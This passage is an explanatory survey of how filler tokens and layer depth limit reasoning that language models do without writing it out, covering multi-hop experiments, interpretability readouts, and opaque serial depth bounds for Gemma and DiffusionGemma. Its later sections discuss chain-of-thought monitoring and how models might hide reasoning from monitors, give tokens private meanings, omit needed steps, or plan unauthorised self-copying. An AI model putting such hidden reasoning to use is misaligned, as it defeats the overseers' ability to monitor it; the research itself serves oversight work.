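The researchers also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and letting it produce its own filler. On multiplication, the filler settled into the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits within about 30 training steps. Compared with ten examples and no filler, this raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct by about one percentage point, but the accuracy of a single attempt hardly improved. The researchers speculate, without direct evidence, that filler lets the model consider several candidate answers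 within one pass, which would make its attempts more varied but not individually more accurate. A simpler reading is that a reward for the final answer gives the model little guidance about what to compute at each filler position, which would fit the earlier results on parity and 3SUM.

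## Chains of facts and equations

To name the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, a model first has to identify the capital. Two large open models answered such questions more accurately with filler dots than without, and they gained even more on systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before. These gains are compatible with the theory that dots add no serial steps, because the chains in these questions are short and have a fixed length. A model with about 60 layers can fit a few dependent steps into one pass, and dots can still help with the work inside each step.

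### Questions that take several facts

Researchers call such questions multi-hop. Each hop looks up one fact about the result of the hop before:

$$e_1 = r_1(e_0), \qquad e_2 = r_2(e_1), \qquad \dots, \qquad e_k = r_k(e_{k-1})$$

When $e_0$ is Haryana, applying $r_1$, "the capital of", gives Chandigarh, and applying $r_2$, "the last letter of", to Chandigarh gives h. Chandigarh is the bridge entity, an intermediate result that the question doesn't name. Latent multi-hop reasoning means getting from $e_0$ to $e_k$ without writing down the bridge entities.

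In a 2026 study of two-hop and three-hop questions, Ryan Greenblatt tested commercial models on facts they had learned in ordinary training. Brauer and colleagues report that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Claude Opus 4 and other recent models also did better on multi-hop questions with filler, without special training on it.

The 18% suggests Gemini 3 Pro can sometimes get through three hops in a single pass even without filler. But a correct answer doesn't prove the model followed the chain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer correctly because it saw her name and "United States" in the same training texts, or because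 it guessed a common answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

Using made-up facts is another way to rule out shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up but could succeed when one was real. The failures show that a model can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them.

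Accuracy also falls as the number of hops grows. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two small models on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, without filler. They separated the questions for which a model knew every single fact from those for which it didn't. Their counts give the following success rates on the questions where it knew every fact:

| Hops | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3 8B |
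|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% of 531 | 59% of 1,029 |
| 3 | 27% of 499 | 41% of 807 |
| 4 | 19% of 220 | 41% of 672 |

GPT-J gets worse with every hop, as we would expect if the chain has to fit into a fixed number of layers. Llama 3 does no worse on four hops than on three. Shortcuts could explain that, because a model that guesses the answer from its associations doesn't need more layers for a longer chain.

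Two hops are hard for small models even when the links are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives the model only seven sentences and requires it to follow one link and then retrieve a birth year. Guessing is right a third of the time. Without background text, transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% after training on a trillion tokens, and every other model stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text mostly removed the larger models' advantage.

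### Four tasks with dots

Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 four kinds of question, each with at least one hidden intermediate value. The filler came between the question and the word "Answer:", and the prompt contained five solved examples with the same filler. The models had to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy without filler and with the filler that Brauer and colleagues highlight for each task.

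| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128) | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | last letter of the capital of Haryana (h) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? (164) | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

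The systems of equations also include variables irrelevant to the question, so the model has to identify the relevant ones. Kimi K2 got an easier version, with smaller constants and every multiplier set to 2, because it did much worse than DeepSeek V3 on the original. The two models' scores in that row are therefore not comparable, but their gains are.

With 800 questions, sampling error on the equations is under two points, and every length of filler tested gave a significant gain. DeepSeek V3's 3-point gain on two facts is much smaller but probably not chance either. With counting tokens, 9% of its answers changed from wrong to right, and a paired test gave a p-value of about 0.0005.

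Surprisingly, both models gained most on evaluating the equations, the most sequential of the four tasks. DeepSeek V3 gained least on adding two facts, which is the most parallel task because the two lookups don't depend on each other. A low starting point can't explain the difference, because Kimi K2 started lower on the equations than DeepSeek V3 did on two facts and still doubled its score. Complexity classes don't explain it either, because they describe how difficulty grows with input size, and all four tasks have a fixed size.

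Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. When DeepSeek V3 added a number to one fact, accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. Accuracy rose with the length of the filler, levelled off and then fell at very long lengths. Qwen 3 480B, though also large, improved only slightly on letters, from 43% to 47%, and not at all on addition.

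The researchers also tested Kimi K2.5, which its developer trained to reason in writing, but prevented it from doing so. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on chains of two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations. They then let the model write the filler itself, with instructions not to reason in words. Of 1,300 attempts, 927 followed the format. In these, accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. As discussed earlier, dots that the model writes are no more useful as a record of results than dots that someone else inserts.

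### What the dots hold

Models may gain accuracy from the dots without computing anything about the question there. Blocking attention from the dots to the question made no difference for Qwen3-235B on multiplication, so that model evidently gained in some other way. Brauer and colleagues looked for computation at the dots by measuring attention, reading values out of the hidden vectors, and moving stored vectors from one question to another.

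Attention in DeepSeek V3 shifts towards the dots when filler is added. Without filler, the share of the answer position's attention that goes to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that share drops to 3–4%, and the dots receive 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are a hundred. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots, so information can pass from the question through the dots to the answer. These measurements come from 100 one-fact questions, and they don't show what information passes between positions.

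To see what the dots contain, the researchers applied the logit lens, as Bharadwaj did on 3SUM. On the two-fact questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, with ten dots, the values were easiest to read at these places:

| Value | Best place to read it | Share of questions where it ranked first among numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | the word "Filler:" just before the dots, layer 50 | 79% |
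| Second atomic number | one of the dots, layer 51 | 58% |
| Their sum | the answer position, layer 59 | 89% |

The two lookups become readable at almost the same layer but in different places, and the sum follows several layers later. The dots provide extra width, which lets the model store the two facts side by side, but the model still needs both before it can add them.

When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still present but the sum was not. The sum was among the two top-ranked numbers in 22% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones, and in 11% and 1% for Kimi K2. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a similar failure on chains of facts, citing work in which models found the bridge entity but later layers often didn't use it.

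Dots may have helped so little on two facts because the model retrieves the facts in late layers. If the atomic numbers are ready only around layer 50, about ten layers are left for the sum. More dots can give each number its own position, but they can't make either number available in an earlier layer. This is a conjecture, since a value may be in the vector in some other form before the logit lens can read it as a token. In the letter task, the capital was missing more often when the answer was wrong, so the lookup itself seems to be part of the problem there.

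The transplants are the best evidence that the models use the information stored at the dots. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on two questions, then replaced the vectors stored at the dots of one question with those from the other (the donor), changing nothing else. In 500 pairs of one-fact questions that had different facts but the same number to add, the donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations, in 409 pairs with different middle values, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of these pairs, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6%.

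Most transplants that changed an answer on the equations only made it wrong, which is weak evidence because any damage can do that. But damage alone wouldn't raise one particular number by more than 200 places. Full swaps may be rare because the answer position can still access the original question directly.

A more precise version of the experiment used two-fact questions with 50 dots. The researchers first identified the 12 positions, out of 53, where the first atomic number was readable. Replacing all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 places, replacing only those 12 moved it up by 65, and replacing the other 41 moved it up by 12. The pattern was the same for the second atomic number, which was readable at 16 positions. The positions where a number is readable are therefore the ones that matter most for the answer.

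### Dots compared with written steps

If dots worked like written steps, a model would use each dot to take one more step along the chain. Brauer and colleagues tested this on the systems of equations by applying the logit lens to 500 questions in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and steps written out in a fixed format.

In the example with ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the question asks for 3da − 79, and the chain is

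$$51 \;\to\; 102 \;\to\; 81 \;\to\; 243 \;\to\; 164.$$

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through this chain at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in the top ones. With 25 dots, the same values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its steps, each value appears just before the place where the model writes it, and the next pass starts from that value.

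| | Where the values appear | Longest chain of dependent layers |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | in order of depth, at the answer position | about 60 |
| 25 dots | in the same order of depth, across the dots | about 60 |
| Written steps | one after another, each just before the model writes it | about 60 for every token, so at least 240 |

The last figure assumes one token for each of the three intermediate results. The dots here seem to work like an ordinary single pass with more room to compute, rather than like a written derivation with the words removed.

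Part of this result follows from the model's architecture, because the model can triple 81 only in a layer above the one where 81 becomes available, whichever dots it uses. But the architecture doesn't determine whether the model computes 81 at all. The model could first merge the two equations into 6ab − 142, as in the merging of neighbouring permutations, and then compute 306 and 164 without computing 81 or 243.

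The values that the researchers recovered from the dots favour the step-by-step route. They added up each token's score across all the dots and the upper half of the layers, using 1,824 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, and checked which numbers of the chain were among the top five:

| Value in the chain | In the example | Among the top five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the prompt | 51 | 22% |
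| After the first multiplication | 102 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 81 | 95% |
| After the second multiplication | 243 | 86% |
| Answer | 164 | 65% |

As a control, they scored each question against the list from a different question, and the middle variable was in the top five only about 1% of the time. The low figures for the first two values may be partly due to the method, which ignores the lower half of the layers.

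The right values can be identified without a human who already knows them. On two-fact questions, the researchers gave the 50 top-ranked tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked which two numbers the original model had been working with. One list started with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and had "5" a little further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. For DeepSeek V3, Sonnet's first two guesses were both right in 82% of cases. This fell to 36% when the lists contained only numbers, so Sonnet was matching numbers to element names rather than doing the arithmetic.

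Brauer and colleagues caution that their comparison between dots and written steps is a visual summary of one task and doesn't establish that the model uses two different algorithms. The comparison also covers only one model and one length of chain, and averaging over 500 questions could hide a minority that the model solves differently. The conclusion about depth doesn't depend on this comparison, because the limit of about 60 layers for dots that somebody else inserts holds whatever the logit lens finds.

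### Answers that surface too early

On chains of natural facts, the layer order can be misleading. Many researchers had assumed that models handle hops in sequence, with the bridge entity in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions that the models had answered correctly. They used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one token and layer into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there, so that the generated text reveals what the vector held.

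On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order. The bridge entity was first readable at the name in the question, around layer 5 on average, and the answer was first readable at the last token, around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at the name around layer 6, so the model can't have derived the answer from that entity.

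Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers recall many facts associated with the words in the question, possibly including the answer, and attention in later layers selects one. An answer recalled early then works like a hunch, and they found that such hunches matter more in weaker models and on questions with more hops. Readings from the lowest layers are noisy, but the order was also reversed after they filtered the output for noise.

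A model may not need three dependent steps to answer a three-hop question, and filler may help on such questions partly by improving recall. The equations are a more reliable test because their variable names are nonsense and their numbers are random, so no training text can have linked the question to its answer, 164. Adding a random number to a fact has the same advantage.

### How many steps fit into one pass

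Suppose a model needs $c$ layers to complete one hop and has $L$ layers. If it has to finish each hop before it starts the next, then

$$\text{hops in one pass} \le \frac{L}{c}.$$

If each hop took ten layers, to pick an illustrative figure, a model with 60 layers would be limited to six hops. Adding dots can't raise this limit, because the formula doesn't include the number of positions. Dots can make each hop more reliable, which can greatly improve accuracy on chains below the limit.

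An experiment that gave models extra depth supports this picture. Brauer and colleagues describe a study by Biran and colleagues, who found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and do the second lookup in later ones. When they copied vectors from late layers back into early ones and let the model continue, it corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. Like writing a token, this copying lets early layers use a result from later ones, but without producing text. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, many failures of this kind happen because the model completes the first hop too late, and depth is the main bottleneck for reasoning that models don't write out.

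In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues measured the limit in small models trained from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The number of layers a model needed grew linearly with the number of hops. In the model they examined most closely, the bridge entities appeared one after another from shallow layers to deep ones. They also proved a lower bound suggesting that this growth in depth may be unavoidable for transformers.

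More hops also took far more training data. In their larger data set, with 500 people and 20 relations, they tried several amounts and counted a task as learned once accuracy on new questions passed 80%:

| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest amount of training data that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 questions |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million |

With half as much data, accuracy was 5% on three hops and 6% on four. The main cause was the number of ways to combine the relations. When the first two relations were the same in every question, the model learned four hops from 20,000 questions. Lower accuracy on longer chains can therefore result from too little training rather than too few layers, and it is hard to tell which from data on large commercial models.

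The limit is looser when every link is in the prompt. A model can then merge links before it knows where the chain starts, as it would when turning the two equations above into 6ab − 142. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates how many steps of this kind a transformer with $L$ layers and long enough vectors can complete in one pass, and puts the maximum between

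$$2^{L-1} - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}.$$

The predicted maximum is 3 to 4 steps for three layers and 31 to 121 steps for six. A trained three-layer model reached its predicted maximum. The number of layers needed to follow a chain in the prompt may therefore grow only as the logarithm of the chain's length.

Facts stored in the weights are harder to merge. To combine "the instructor of" with "the teacher of" before it knows whom the question is about, a model would need the result for every possible person. Filler tokens could in principle provide room for this. In the data set of Yao and colleagues, the people form five groups and every relation leads to the next group, so each bridge entity is one of 100 people. For a four-hop question, 300 dots could look up the next link for all 100 candidates at each of the three bridges in parallel, while another position looks up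 the first link. Two rounds of merging would then give the answer, making three rounds in total instead of four. With enough groups of people, the same method would answer a 16-hop question in five rounds with 1,500 dots.

This is the guessing method for permutations again, with 100 possibilities instead of five. It needs a list of candidates, which the model can't easily have if a bridge entity could be any city or person in the world. The readouts from DeepSeek V3 don't suggest that it uses this method, since they show the values of one chain rather than a table of candidates.

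If filler mainly adds width, its benefit should disappear on chains that are too long for the model's layers to work through. Brauer and colleagues only used equations with a single chained reference, so their data can't show where the benefit ends. Researchers could find that point by adding variables to the chain one at a time. Dots should give higher accuracy than answering immediately on short chains, but not beyond some length, while written steps should still work on much longer chains. Because DeepSeek V3 is an open model, researchers could also check whether the last values readable with the logit lens appear closer to the top layer as the chain grows.

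## How much serial computation fits between written tokens: Gemma models

Layers are only a rough unit of depth, because a layer in one model can do more than a layer in another. The theorems about filler treat the number of layers as an unspecified constant. In 2026, two groups of researchers worked out how to measure the number of sequential steps a real model can take before it has to write something people can read.

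The question comes from AI safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, because the model has to use it on hard tasks. In a standard transformer, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token, so any long enough chain of serial steps must pass through the text.

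This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. A model could give its tokens private meanings, although Korbak and colleagues think that learning from human writing makes this unlikely in current models. A model also doesn't have to write out all of its reasoning, so the visible part could look harmless while the rest stays hidden. The argument also depends on how long the reasoning must be before the model has to write some of it down.

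### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, treat the model as a circuit whose gates handle numbers instead of bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller one, or apply a function such as a square root to a single number. The depth of a function $f$ is then

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths through each circuit from input to output. The circuits can be at most polynomially larger than the model's number of parameters, which rules out giant lookup tables. Taking the minimum means that the result doesn't depend on how a programmer happened to write the calculation.

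To calculate the opaque serial depth, the researchers mark some points in the computation as readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the prompt tokens and every token the model writes. The researchers then find the depth of the computation that leads to each readable point from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one circuit that performs the computation and count its steps. This gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

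### Counting the steps in Gemma 3 1B

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, and the vector at each position has 1,152 entries. Most of the steps come from adding up long lists of numbers. To compare two vectors of this length, for example, the model multiplies matching entries, which takes one step, and adds the 1,152 products in pairs, which takes 11 more. One layer adds up as follows, where $T$ is the number of positions that attention looks at:

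| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations, which rescale the vector to a standard size | 4 × 17 = 68 |
| Attention, except for the sums over positions | 53 |
| Attention, two sums over positions | $2\log_2 T$ |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Adding the results to the existing vector | 2 |
| Total | $151 + 2\log_2 T$ |

Only the third row depends on the length of the text. Attention sums over positions twice in each layer, once to make its weights add up to one and once to take the weighted average, so doubling the number of positions adds two steps per layer.

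In 22 of the 26 layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, which fixes their depth at 169 steps each. The other four layers attend to the whole text. Looking up the first token's vector, the final normalisation and the output take 48 more steps, so the bound for the whole model is

$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times (151 + 2\log_2 T) + 48 = 4370 + 8\log_2 T.$$

At the model's longest input, 32,768 tokens, this comes to 4,490. The larger models in the family have more layers and longer vectors:

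| Model | Layers | Bound at the longest input | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds from a model's code in seconds. Its figures for these models are about 28% higher than the hand counts because it misses some ways to reduce the number of steps. For example, it counts adding a constant after a long sum as an extra step, though the constant could be included in the sum.

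### A thousand filler tokens against a thousand written ones

Under this formula, filler tokens can raise the bound only slightly. For a 1,000-token question, Gemma 3 1B's bound is about 4,450 steps. Adding 1,000 filler tokens doubles the text length $T$, so $\log_2 T$ goes up by one and the bound goes up by 8 steps, or about 0.2%.

For a short question the increase is larger, because the layers with a 512-token window don't fill it at first. Going from 100 tokens to 1,100 adds about 120 steps, still less than 3%. These steps only add up more terms in the same sums, so the model can't use them for further reasoning.

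If the model writes 1,000 tokens instead, each pass still has a bound of at most 4,458 steps, but the passes now form a chain. The answer comes at the end of 1,001 of them:

| For a 1,000-token question | Longest path with no readable token | Longest path in total |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 4,450 | 4,450 |
| 1,000 filler tokens | 4,458 | 4,458 |
| 1,000 written tokens | 4,458 | about 4.5 million |

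This is the 4-against-16 comparison from the four-layer example, made for a real model. By this formula, the text would have to double in length more than 550 times for filler tokens to add as many steps as one written token.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable, and suggest two ways to judge. The user can test whether people, or another model, can answer questions about the reasoning from the text alone, or look at what training optimised the text for. A chain of thought is probably readable if the model mainly learned to imitate human writing. It could be less readable after heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them.

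Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, wanted a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. They call their version NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs are all tokens that got their meaning from that initial training. Newly invented tokens and continuous vectors don't qualify.
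- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own internal vectors.

Sheffield and colleagues also point out that these conditions rule out training that sends corrections backwards through the tokens, from the computation that reads them to the computation that wrote them. Such training would tune the tokens to be useful to later layers, regardless of what they mean to people.

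The rule is deliberately lenient, so a model's NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning later turns its chain of thought into gibberish. This makes the measure predictable, but it also means that a low value isn't evidence that the text is legible. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting NLS depth alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor a model.

### Why the same model gets 1,954 instead of 4,490

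The two groups also count steps differently. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they cap the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates instead of requiring a polynomial size. By hand, they get a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. Three savings explain most of the difference:

1. **Merging operations.** One gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply a nonlinear function. Under the DeepMind rules these are separate steps.
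2. **Packing.** Gemma's vectors hold 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit value. The first round of a sum can then combine four numbers instead of two.
3. **Working in parallel.** The model can compute the scaling factors for most normalisations while it does other work. In the DeepMind count, the four normalisations take 68 steps per layer, one after another.

A layer with a 512-token window then takes 73 steps and a layer that sees the whole text takes 79. Sheffield and colleagues also count the 18 rounds of comparison needed to pick the top-ranked token out of 262,144. The DeepMind count stops before that. The total is

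$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1954.$$

Filler still adds little to the bound on serial computation. In this circuit, the two sums over positions run in parallel, so doubling the text adds one step to each of the four full-length layers. Adding a thousand filler tokens after a thousand-token question raises the bound from 1,934 to 1,938.

The figures depend so much on the counting rules that bounds from the two methods can't be compared. For models whose design is secret, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

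### Depth has mostly followed the number of layers

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × 76 = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the vector length adds only four steps per layer. NLS depth therefore correlates strongly with the number of layers among open models.

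DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception, which Sheffield and colleagues attribute to a flaw in their definition. Each of its 61 layers runs two long loops that rescale a small table of 16 numbers. Each loop adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200, but the loops contain no learned parameters and couldn't do any reasoning worth worrying about. Sheffield and colleagues do consider Kimi K3's extra depth a real, if modest, concern. That model uses a variant of DeltaNet, the recurrent design that tracked swaps in the Python experiments.

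Depth has grown slowly even as models have become much larger. In open models, it has increased roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, which are the ones that a model uses for any given token. A well-known scaling rule recommends increasing active parameters in proportion to the square root of training compute. Depth would then grow as the eighth root of compute. With compute growing fivefold each year, that is

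$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

per year, which doubles depth every three to four years. This is an extrapolation, and developers may find it worthwhile to add layers faster. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

Less is public about the largest commercial models. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

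Small yearly increases in serial depth matter less than a change in design. A latent-reasoning model that fed its top-layer vector back 1,000 times would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. *Recurrent KV-Cache Sharing May Undermine the Bounded-Depth Argument for CoT Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar problem in some looped transformers.

### DiffusionGemma, where readability decides the answer

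DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block up to 48 times instead of writing tokens from left to right. Each revision is a pass through the model that starts from the result of the previous one. Filler dots also give a model extra positions, but the model makes only one pass over them.

From one revision to the next, the model carries over the current text of the canvas and a vector for each position. This vector is the average of the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. It can represent several candidates for a position at once, even though only one appears in the text.

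In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind calculated the opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that these intermediate states are readable. They used the automatic calculator and a text of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the matching ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
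| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly eight to ten times as deep as Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 figure is too high because the calculator counts a sorting step that only makes the model run faster. The bound for the larger Gemma 4 31B is only 13,750.

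To test whether the states are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only a few likely tokens per position in the vectors and replaced the probabilities of all the others with a constant. When they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. The model therefore seems to need little from these vectors beyond a short list of tokens.

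They then checked what those words were, using 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold were the final word for that position or a nearby one, or something similar in meaning. The vectors therefore seem to carry mostly guesses at the final text.

The evidence is weaker for individual problems than on average. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers in which each depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text left out a step that the model needed. Engels and colleagues also caution that a different training method could make the vectors much harder to read.

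Under the Redwood rule, DiffusionGemma counts as deep whatever these tests find, because the vectors aren't tokens from its initial training. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that translating internal vectors will work as well on larger models. Engels and colleagues see a successful translation as a reason to count the states as readable. The two groups don't really disagree about the architecture, but what they count as readable changes the depth by a factor of about 26.

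### Having depth and using it

A bound of thousands of steps doesn't show that a model can do anywhere near that many steps of reasoning. Most of the steps in the Gemma count come from adding up long lists, and the definition counts them whether or not the sums are useful.

Gemma 3 12B has a bound of 8,754, but in the letter-swap test it could only guess the result of four swaps when Xin made it answer immediately. Once the model has read the swaps, a circuit needs only six steps to merge them, because the merging takes two rounds and each round is one step of ANDs and two of ORs.

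*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models layer by layer. Layers in the second half changed the vectors much less than layers in the first half, and skipping them had a much smaller effect on later computation and on the output. The paper found no evidence that the models used more layers to build on intermediate results when questions had many hops. When simple maps were trained to predict a deeper model's vectors from a shallower model's, each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers.

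*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly reports that larger models effectively use about the same share of their layers as smaller ones. Models can still chain some steps across layers, as DeepSeek V3 did on the systems of equations. The findings suggest that training doesn't automatically turn extra layers into longer chains of reasoning.

A model can't do a task that needs more serial steps than the bound without writing something down, but it may or may not be able to do a task that needs fewer. It is hard to show that a specific task needs more steps than the bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, which circuits of logarithmic depth can't do in general if a widely believed conjecture holds. The conjecture is about how depth grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't give the size at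 which a planning problem would exceed Gemma's 4,490 steps.

### Reasoning that needs width

By design, opaque serial depth also doesn't measure how much a model can compute in parallel. On the systems of equations, the fillers that helped DeepSeek V3 included 25 dots, which would barely change its depth. With enough positions, a model could carry out a very large search like 3SUM while staying far below all the bounds in this section, and none of the search would have to appear in the text.

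Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the total arithmetic a system can do without passing through readable text. By this measure, an ordinary transformer reading a full-length text scores about the same as a model that reasons in vectors, because one pass over many positions already takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The measure would mainly single out groups of models that exchange vectors instead of text.

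How much this gap matters for safety depends on whether dangerous tasks need serial reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues expect the worst cases, such as a model setting up unauthorised copies of itself, to need it, because a model could consider many plans in parallel but would eventually have to develop and revise one. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call it an open question.
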